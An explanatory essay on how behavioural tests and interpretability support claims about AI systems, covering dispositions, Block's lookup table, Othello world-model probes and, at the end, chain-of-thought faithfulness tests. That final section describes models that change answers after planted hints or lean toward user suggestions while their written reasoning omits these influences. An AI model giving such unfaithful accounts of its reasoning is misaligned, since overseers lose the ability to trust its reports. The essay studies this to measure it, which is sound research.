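# Behavioural tests and mechanistic interpretability as evidence for the properties of AI systems

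## What it takes to attribute a property to an AI system

People who build, study and regulate AI systems often describe them in psychological terms. They say that a model believes something, is biased against a group of people, responds to reasons or pursues a goal. Each of these claims goes beyond any single output, because it concerns what the system is like and what it would do in other situations. Behavioural tests and mechanistic interpretability can both provide evidence about such claims. A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out. Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal computation to explain its behaviour.

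A test from child psychology shows why it is hard to infer a system's properties from its output. A boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is away someone moves it to a green one. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it. A child who answers "the blue cupboard" seems to distinguish Maxi's belief from the facts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also tend to pass tests of this kind. They might do so by tracking what Maxi believes, but a model whose training text contained the story and its answer could give the same reply without tracking anyone's belief. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the case to show that one correct answer fits both explanations.

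Changing the story narrows the possible explanations for a model's answer. If the cupboards have transparent doors, Maxi can see where the chocolate went, but a model that merely reproduces the familiar ending will still answer "blue". Ullman (2023) and Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) found that some models make this kind of mistake, applying false-belief reasoning to stories that only look like the classic test. Passing every such variation is still indirect evidence, because the variations rule out particular shortcuts and nobody has a complete list of them.

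### From text to activations and back

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which updates them with information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for the word "look" come to reflect the earlier part of the story about Maxi. The numbers that the network computes along the way are called its activations. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next.

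A model's activations change with each input, but its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, stay the same after training. So any property that lasts across conversations must come from the weights or from text and software added around the model.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, from a model's activations. In an internal intervention, researchers replace, remove or add to activations during a run to observe the effect on the output. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers associate with a concept.

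Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for the thing in the world that it stands for. They recommend following philosophers in calling the first a representation's vehicle and the second its content. If a researcher finds a direction that separates "Maxi thinks blue" from "Maxi thinks green", that direction is a vehicle. Its content might be Maxi's belief, or it might be something simpler, such as which cupboard the story mentions first.

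### Dispositions and capacities

Many of the properties that people attribute to AI systems are dispositions, or tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A thing can have a disposition even if those circumstances never arise, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On the simplest definition, x is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if x would do M if C occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis and names Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among its supporters. The definition is attractive to people who test AI models because it makes testing look as easy as bringing about C and seeing whether M follows.

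However, C can interfere with the disposition. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire go dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is disposed to conduct when touched, but it would not conduct if touched. Philosophers call such a disposition "finkish". The device can also work in reverse, bringing a dead wire to life at the moment of contact, so that the conditional is true of a wire that lacks the disposition. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, noted that the first device could simply be a fast circuit-breaker. He also imagined a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass and is ready to cast a protective spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass is fragile, since it is a perfect duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line, but it would not break if struck.

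In other cases the object keeps its disposition, but something blocks the effect. A glass in thick packing material does not break when struck, even though the packing has not changed the glass. Philosophers call the packing a mask. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man nearby hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart whenever he hears that sound, so the dish would break if struck, but not because it is fragile.

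Not everyone accepts these verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass has lost its disposition to break when struck, and has only the disposition to break when struck without packing. Lewis's answer is that dispositions depend on what a thing is like in itself, so two perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature must share them. On his repaired account, x is disposed to do M in C when x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and x kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause M. He called B the causal basis of the disposition. This repair deals with the wire and the sorcerer, but it does less well with packing, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still does not break.

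These ideas apply to AI models with little change. The weights of a deployed model normally stay fixed during a conversation, so a test can mask a disposition that rests on the weights alone but cannot remove it. Imagine a chatbot with a tendency to insult users and a filter that deletes insults before anyone sees them. Tests of the product would find no insults, but the tendency would show again if someone ran the model without the filter. A prompt can also act as a mimic if it pushes the model so hard towards an answer that almost any model would give it. Lewis's causal basis gives a principled reason to look inside the model, because the presence of B distinguishes a masked disposition from an absent one.

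Other attributions concern capacities. Reasons-responsiveness, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made central to their theory of moral responsibility, is the capacity to recognise considerations for or against an act and to act differently when they change. A capacity can go unused. Someone with paralysis, for example, may think of a sensible reply but have no means of giving it. A system that fails a test may therefore lack the capacity, or may have it and be unable to show it. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a base model, one that has not yet had the extra training that turns it into an assistant. It may be unable to answer a false-belief question in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct ending.

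### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even if a system would respond correctly to anything anyone typed, this would not settle whether it is intelligent. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, in the broad sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of verbal inputs.

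Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up its replies in a very long list of conversations. English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. In his example, a team of programmers writes down every one of them in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by asking at each turn what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine narrows the search to conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Its answers are sensible throughout, and it would have answered any other question just as well. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the intelligence in its answers is the programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour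 is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block's own rough estimate was 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a later calculation by Drew McDermott, in which a table for fifty exchanges needs 10^22278 entries. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami raises a different objection in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

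Block's argument, if it succeeds, shows that behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but behaviour could still be good evidence of it. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's lookup-table machine is logically possible and works out how much a tester can still learn. He compares testing to throwing darts at random at a board with a red region of unknown size. If three quarters of the darts hit red, the region is probably large, and the chance that this conclusion is badly wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of darts. Shieber counts a system as having a general capacity if it answers correctly on at least half of all possible inputs, and he passes it if it succeeds on three quarters of a random sample. The probability of passing a system that falls below the threshold is then at most about 1 in 500 for a hundred samples, and about 1 in 10^27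 for a thousand. No physical device could store the whole table, so a pass is also strong evidence that the system is not using one.

That is a strong result, but it depends on sampling at random from a huge space of inputs, which tests of AI models seldom do. Although no computer can store every possible conversation, a model can easily memorise the answers to a few thousand published test questions, such as the Maxi story. The lookup-table objection therefore still applies to tests whose answers a model may have memorised, and the remedy is to use new questions.

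### Is behaviour evidence at all?

Some critics of AI evaluation go further than Block and argue that a tester should not trust behaviour at all without some independent reason to think the system is the kind that could have the property. They point to how quickly people see minds where there are none. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and returning stock phrases, and Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

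Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, states the rule that behavioural tests provide no evidence of general cognitive abilities in an AI unless there is a theoretical reason to suppose that it has or lacks them. He sees this rule applied in the writings of Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and of Gary Marcus. Bender and Koller take the crucial theoretical feature to be symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to, while Marcus takes it to be a certain kind of structured internal representation.

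Rushing's objection is that the rule, once put into probabilities, has an absurd consequence. Let H be the hypothesis that the system has the ability, E its success on the test and A the presence of the theoretical feature. The rule, together with what its defenders say about when behaviour does count, comes to four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). Success alone does not change the probability of the ability.
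2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). Given the feature, success raises it.
3. P(H | not-E, not-A) < P(H | not-A). Without the feature, failure lowers it.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). Adding the feature to success raises it further.

It follows that P(A | not-E) > P(A | E). Failure on the test makes the feature more likely than success does.

To see why, suppose that a system with the feature has the ability with probability 0.9 if it passes the test and 0.7 if it fails, and that a system without the feature has the ability with probability 0.3 if it passes and 0.1 if it fails. Passing then raises the probability of the ability whether or not the system has the feature. But Condition 1 requires the overall probability to be the same after a pass as after a failure, say 0.5. That is possible only if a third of the systems that pass have the feature, compared with two thirds of those that fail. Failing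 the test would then count as evidence of the feature. In Rushing's illustration, a trash can becomes a better candidate for symbol grounding because it does not answer our questions, and an undergraduate becomes a worse one by answering them.

A defender might say that behaviour provides very little evidence instead of none. Rushing argues that this leads to a dilemma in which either the old absurdity returns in most cases, or success on the test has to be so common that nearly everything passes. This part of the argument is less convincing, because Rushing measures evidence by the difference it makes to a probability. Suppose the feature is rare, found in 1.5% of the systems that pass and 1% of those that fail, and the ability hardly ever occurs without it. Suppose also that, among systems with the feature, 90% of those that pass have the ability and 30% of those that fail do. The probability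 of the ability is then about 1.4% after a pass and 0.3% after a failure. Success raises the probability by only about one percentage point, and nothing absurd follows. It also multiplies the probability more than fourfold, and the final figure is low because the starting point was low.

The strict rule therefore fails, but a tester can still be cautious by starting from a low probability. Rushing similarly advises testers to weigh behaviour using their best causal models of how a system might have produced it, and to revise those models when the behaviour surprises them.

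### Three levels of evidence

Interpretability researchers hope to provide causal models of how a system produces its answers. Van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence for claims about machine cognition into three levels. The behavioural level covers what the system does when researchers treat it as a black box. The representational level covers what information its activations encode, which researchers study mainly with probes. The mechanistic level covers whether the system uses that information, which researchers test by intervening on its internals.

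For false-belief stories there is some evidence at every level. In a 2024 study, Zhu and colleagues trained probes on two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and could read off the protagonist's belief and the true state of affairs separately. When they pushed the activations along the directions the probes had found, the models' performance changed, including on tasks the probes had not been trained on. This is much better evidence of belief-tracking than a correct answer to a question about the story, but it does not show that the representation is robust. Also in 2024, Bortoletto and colleagues found that models' internal representations of other people's beliefs shifted with changes of wording that should make no difference. Behavioural tests had already shown similar brittleness.

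Internal evidence can sometimes distinguish between explanations that behaviour could hardly separate. A rhyming couplet looks the same whether its writer planned the rhyme or found it only on reaching the end of the line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote such couplets. Features for candidate rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or injected a different one, the second line changed.

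Evidence of this quality is scarce. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that behavioural evidence dominates for every capability they review. They base this on their own grading of the literature, not a count of papers, and the grades are a little less uniform than the conclusion. They rate behavioural work ahead of representational and mechanistic work for linguistic understanding, theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others think and want) and self-knowledge. For world models (internal representations of an environment), they rate all three levels as "growing". For agents (models that act through tools over many steps), they find almost no representational or mechanistic work. One cause of the scarcity is that internal methods need a model's weights, which limits most outside researchers to small open models and narrow tasks. When a developer studies its own large model, others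 may be unable to repeat the work.

The behavioural and mechanistic levels also overlap. Williams and colleagues call a sharp opposition between the two approaches misleading at best. Researchers see the effect of an internal intervention in the model's output, so mechanistic work relies on behavioural evidence. Patterns of error can also be evidence for one algorithm over another before anyone examines the network's internals. Internal methods introduce different sources of error. A powerful probe may learn to do the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, and the model may not use the information that a probe can decode.

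### Putting numbers on it

How much a finding supports a claim depends on a comparison. One needs the probability of the finding if the property is present and its probability if the property is absent. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for using it:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model tracks the beliefs of characters in stories, which is odds of 3 to 7. The model then passes a new false-belief test. Models that track beliefs pass with probability 0.9, and models that don't pass with probability 0.6 because the wording follows familiar patterns. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, so the odds rise to 4.5 to 7 and the probability rises to about 39%. The increase is small because models without the property would often pass too.

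Next the tester looks inside the model and finds, say, that intervening on a supposed belief direction shifts the answer as predicted. This finding has probability 0.6 if the model tracks beliefs and 0.1 if it does not, a ratio of 6, so the probability that the model tracks beliefs rises from 39% to about 79%. The internal finding is stronger evidence than the test result, even though it is less likely to occur in a model that has the property, because it rarely occurs in a model that lacks it.

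The two ratios can be multiplied only if the findings are independent given whether the model has the property, and often they will not be. Suppose that in models without the property, a single shallow cue, such as the standard phrasing of the Maxi story, produces both the correct answer and the apparent belief direction. In the extreme case, every such model that shows the internal finding also passes the test. Since 60% of models without the property pass and 10% show the internal finding, the finding appears in one in six of those that pass, instead of one in ten. If nothing changes for models that have the property, the second ratio drops from 6 to 3.6, and the final probability is about 70%. Simple multiplication counts the effect of the cue twice. If the second finding only repeats the first, as when a probe merely predicts the answer the model is about to give, it adds no evidence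 and the tester's probability should stay at 39%.

In practice, the probability of a result when the property is absent is the harder one to estimate. A researcher has to run the same test or probe on systems that lack the property, and people disagree about which systems lack belief or reasons-responsiveness. Without that comparison, even a striking internal result can be very weak evidence. For example, a probe flexible enough to learn the task by itself will appear to detect Maxi's belief in almost any network that has processed the story, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

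## Does a model trained on Othello moves represent the board?

Games are a good place to test the claim that a network trained only to continue sequences can come to represent the situation behind them. Researchers often call such a representation a world model. People disagree about which systems have beliefs, but they can agree on where the discs are in a game of Othello, because a short program can work out the position from the list of moves. Researchers can then compare that position with what they find inside a network.

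Much of this work uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

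### Legal moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre. The data didn't include the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another from a much smaller collection of human championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic-game version and 5.17% of the time for the championship version, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

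Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised games. Black has four possible opening moves, so generating a new training set without any game that began with C5 removed a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on this set made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data. Some of the positions may have occurred in training, because different orders of moves can produce the same board, but the network receives only moves, not boards.

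This rules out a table of whole games, the small-scale version of Block's machine, but does not show what the network does instead. The network might work out the full board or only the parts that matter for the next move, or it might combine many rules of thumb about which squares tend to be playable after which moves.

In some games, a program can make legal moves at a high rate with no information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Legal moves are much harder to pick by chance in Othello, as the untrained network's score shows, but the example is a reason to look for evidence besides the rate of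 legal moves.

### Training a probe

Li and colleagues ran the network on partial games and saved its activations at the latest move, 512 numbers for each layer. A program that follows the rules of Othello supplied the correct label for every square: black, white or empty. (Researchers who train probes for truth have no such rulebook.) A linear probe for one square multiplies the activations x by a table of weights W, which gives a score for each label. A standard function, softmax, then turns the three scores into probabilities:

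label probabilities = softmax(Wx)

Training adjusts W until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, while the network's own weights stay the same. Li and colleagues trained each probe on 80% of the examples and measured how often it was wrong on the other 20%. They also trained nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer between the activations and the scores, so they can detect combinations that a weighted sum would miss.

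A probe's error rate has to be compared with a baseline. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong on 47% of squares, because that is the average share that are occupied. A network with random weights is a more demanding baseline, because its activations still contain the moves in scrambled form, which is enough to tell which squares are occupied. A probe that identified the occupied squares but guessed their colours would be wrong on half of them, or about 23.5% of all squares.

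These are the lowest error rates that Li and colleagues found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on trained networks than on random ones, while the nonlinear probes did far better. If a nonlinear probe could work out the board by itself from any record of the moves, it should have succeeded on the random networks too. The control isn't perfect, because training could make the record of moves easier to read, which could help the probe work out the board itself.

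### From decoding to use

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A probe can label about three quarters of the squares correctly from a random network, which cannot play Othello. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the difference between carrying information and using it with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but someone navigating with the map does not use that information.

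Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a system to represent a feature. The first is that some state of the system carries information about the feature, and this is the only condition a probe tests. The second is that the system can exploit that information. The third is that exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The fourth is that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

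To test whether the encoded board affected the network's predictions, Li and colleagues altered it. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the change in each later layer, because the network would otherwise partly restore the original position from the earlier moves. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves on the list and the legal moves missing from it.

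Editing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a real game. Over another 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially hard to explain by memorisation, since no training game could have contained those positions.

### "Mine" and "yours"

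Because linear probes had done so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's encoding of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same synthetic-game network and changed only the probes' labels. They called each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then labelled up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% when the discs were labelled black and white.

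"Mine" means black on odd turns and white on even ones, so a probe has to combine that label with whose turn it is to work out which discs are black. A weighted sum cannot do that. A linear probe for black and white can therefore do little more than find the occupied squares and guess their colour, which is why its score was close to the 76% that guessing would produce. The network can predict legal moves without representing black and white, since whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player moving.

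The right labels also made the board simpler to edit. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations in every layer, without a step-by-step search, and the average error fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average error of 0.02.

So when a probe fails, the researchers may have chosen the wrong concepts. The two sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them, but only one matches a simple pattern in the activations. In Othello there were few alternatives to try. For properties such as bias or honesty, nobody has a full list of the categories a network might use, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the property is absent.

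The board representation also doesn't fully explain the network's moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network's top predictions were often all legal at an earlier layer than the first one where a probe could read the whole board. Late in a game most empty squares are playable, so a simpler method may be enough to find legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one circuit for finding legal moves.

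### Different routes to the same state

Two sequences of moves that lead to the same game state have exactly the same legal continuations. If they lead to different states, some continuation, possibly many moves long, is legal after only one of them. Vafa and colleagues based two behavioural measures on these facts, neither of which requires access to a model's activations. Compression measures whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Distinction measures whether it finds the continuations that are legal after only one of two sequences that lead to different states.

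They applied the measures to models trained on taxi routes. They generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real rides in Manhattan and wrote each one as a list of compass directions. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after small random changes to street lengths, and a third on random walks. All three did very well on the usual tests. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from the activations in 91% to 99% of cases. But on compression, where a perfect score is 1, the models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 respectively.

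Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that the models' routes implied. The map from the random-walk model contained streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

These faults had practical consequences for some of the models. The shortest-route model produced valid routes 99% of the time, but this fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being swapped for a random legal one, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. Despite its strange map, the random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were random detours. This mismatch may arise partly because the compression measure is strict. In the taxi tests, a model accepted a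 continuation if it gave every step a probability above 1%. If a single continuation is just above that threshold after one route and just below it after another, the pair of routes counts as a complete failure. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds and acceptance rules, but a low score can still come from differences that hardly affect driving.

Of Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, the one trained on synthetic games did well on both measures and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The championship network did badly on both and failed as soon as detours began. Some of its inconsistency could be harmless, because the order of moves may carry information about the human players that helps predict their next moves. The detour failures are harder to dismiss as harmless. A nonlinear probe could label about 90% of squares correctly from this network's activations, so decodable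 information about the board did not guarantee that the network would handle unfamiliar play.

### Learning something new

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks can use what they learn about a system to answer new questions about it, as a scientist with a good model can. They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of new orbits were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

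The model predicted forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas to fit its predictions found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and one made force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, velocities and relative positions. The original model could predict orbits accurately without that law, just as Kepler predicted them from geometric patterns before Newton explained them.

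Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games and examined their answers on others. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) already trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for telling boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, so Othello training had not made the transformer any better at learning about boards. In four other types of network, Othello training raised the first score but lowered the second.

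The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When trained to output the full board, the networks often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

This is compatible with the 99.6% accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probes because the two tests measure different things. Training the probes to find directions already present in the network's activations took around 100,000 examples. The newer test uses small sets of examples and measures which information a network relies on first when it learns a task. The Othello network's activations also contain information about legal moves and recent captures, and the network may rely on that instead during further training. A low score is therefore good evidence about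 how the network will generalise, but weak evidence that it has no representation of the board.

### Newer Othello models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full synthetic data, every model produced an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to about 3–6%. Yuan and Søgaard connect this to the difficulty of planning ahead, but they counted only illegal moves as errors, and producing a legal move depends more on tracking the board than on planning. They also found that the different models' internal representations matched closely after a simple mapping, and they consider this stronger evidence of a shared board layout than probes provided.

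*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and altered versions of it. In one version, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, so the same list of moves can produce different boards in the two games. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's board for the other almost as well as that game's own probes, so the network had not built a separate board for each game.

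The network handled disagreements between the rules through a short path in its middle layers. On openings that fitted both games, Chawla and colleagues measured how the network divided probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in the other game. Ordinary Othello's share was 0.48, and steering the path could raise it to 0.68 or lower it to 0.01. Steering a similar component outside the path had no effect. When they switched the path off, the total probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A behavioural test that averaged over ordinary positions would hardly have detected the damage.

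### Dead salmon and rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, feature-finding methods and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

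The paper proposes running the same analysis on a number B of random networks. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random computation would rarely produce such a good score. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Comparing a trained network with randomised ones can overturn results that look convincing. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but did not significantly beat probes on 100 randomised versions of it at any layer. A result from another small model, Pythia-160m, held up better. Probes could already read the latitude and longitude of places fairly well from the initial numbers for the words in their names, but by the final layers, probes on the trained network still did clearly better than probes on networks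 whose layers had random weights. The Othello probes also did much better on the trained network than on a random one, with error rates of 1.7% and 25.4%.

Random baselines do not help when several explanations fit the trained network equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and the paper gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, two internal units each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off one unit, the other still reproduces the behaviour. A search for the smallest part that preserves the behaviour could return either unit, and a preference for simplicity does not help because both are equally simple.

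Further interventions can distinguish between the candidate explanations. When X is 0, setting A to 1 makes the output 1, which refutes the claim that only B matters. Setting B to 1 also makes the output 1, which refutes the claim that only A matters, so the only explanation left is that the network uses both. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

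This may actually happen in the Othello network. If the network has both a board-based method and a simpler one for positions late in the game, a successful edit shows that the board representation can control the predictions, but not that it normally does so alone. The edits are also strong, since Nanda and colleagues intervened on every layer at once.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should say which behaviour they want to explain and which kinds of explanation they considered. They should compare the result with random or partly randomised networks and report how much it varies with the data and the choice of method. If several explanations still fit, they should report them all. These steps let readers see how much ambiguity remains.

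### What "has a world model" can mean

Chawla and colleagues define a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. By that definition, the network trained on synthetic games has a model of the Othello board. The definition requires only that the information is present, so the taxi models come close to having a model of the driver's position, even though their routes imply an impossible map.

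Yetman's conditions require more, and the synthetic-game network plausibly meets them. Its activations encode the board state, editing them changes its predictions to fit the edited board, and it still predicts legal moves after detours. The case for the championship network is weaker because its behaviour is not robust. There is no causal evidence for the taxi models because Vafa and colleagues did not edit the encoded position.

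Vafa and colleagues (2024) instead say that a model recovers the world behind its data if it can produce all the legal sequences and no others. This condition concerns only behaviour. A complete table of Othello games would meet it without representing a board. A network that tracked the board perfectly would also fail it if it made mistakes in turning the board into moves.

People who say that a network has a world model often expect it to apply what it has learned to new problems. Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2025, and the Othello and planetary networks did badly. The best-supported claim is therefore that a network trained on enough random games represents the Othello board and uses that representation to predict legal moves. There is little evidence that it would use the representation for anything else.

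## Which reason moved the model when a hint changed its answer?

An Othello network outputs only moves, but you can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. If this text gave the real reasons for an answer, reading it would be a much easier way to study a model than training probes. An explanation is faithful to the degree that its reasons are the ones that produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still be sensible, as when a manager promotes someone out of friendship but cites their good work.

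### Planting a hint

A researcher can test faithfulness by asking a model the same question twice, once in its plain form and once with a cue that points to a particular answer, h. The cue might be a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the remark. Two numbers describe the result:

effect of the hint = P(answer h given the hint) − P(answer h without it)

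acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives h on 10 of them without the hint and on 60 with it. The effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the original 10 answers stay the same, 50 answers have switched to h. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those 50 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 30%. Someone who read the reasoning in the other 35 would not learn that the hint influenced the answer.

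The acknowledgement rate can mislead when the model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model gives h with probability 20% on every question and the hint has no effect. On average, the model will give an answer other than h in the first run and h in the second on 16 of the 100 questions. These look like switches caused by the hint, but a perfectly faithful model would have no reason to mention it, so its acknowledgement rate could be 0%. Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking each question many times with and without the hint and comparing the probabilities of h.

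Counting mentions also takes judgement, because a model may bring up the hint only to dismiss it, or may present it as a check on an answer it had already reached. If the model leaves the hint out, it may have settled on h because of the hint and then written a justification. Or the hint may have led it to write arguments for h, which then made h more likely. In the second case the arguments helped produce the answer, so the explanation is incomplete rather than false.

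Turpin and colleagues did some of the earliest work of this kind in 2023. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Turpin's team designed tasks to draw out unfaithful explanations, and found that models' explanations left out several influences, including a tendency to agree with the user's suggestions. In one task, a model had to choose between two people with almost no information. Turpin's team added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying, which the model could use to justify a choice based on a stereotype.

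### Changing one concept at a time

Planting a hint tests only for an influence the researcher has already thought of. Matton and colleagues instead alter each piece of information in a question in turn and compare its effect on the answer with how often the model's explanations mention it. They call these pieces of information concepts.

To measure the effect of a concept, they compare the model's answers before and after the change using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(y) is the probability of answer y before the change and p′(y) its probability afterwards, then

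D = Σ p′(y) ln [p′(y) / p(y)]

D is zero when the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. If a change raises the probability of h on one question from 10% to 60%, and all the other answers are counted as one, D is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. When a concept has several alternative values, its effect is the average of D over all of them.

The second measurement is the share of the model's explanations that imply the concept made a difference. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measurements across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely, and negative if they do the reverse.

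Another language model, GPT-4o, listed the concepts, rewrote the questions and judged which concepts each explanation treated as influential. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question. They then used a statistical model to pool information across questions, assuming that concepts of the same type have effects of similar size.

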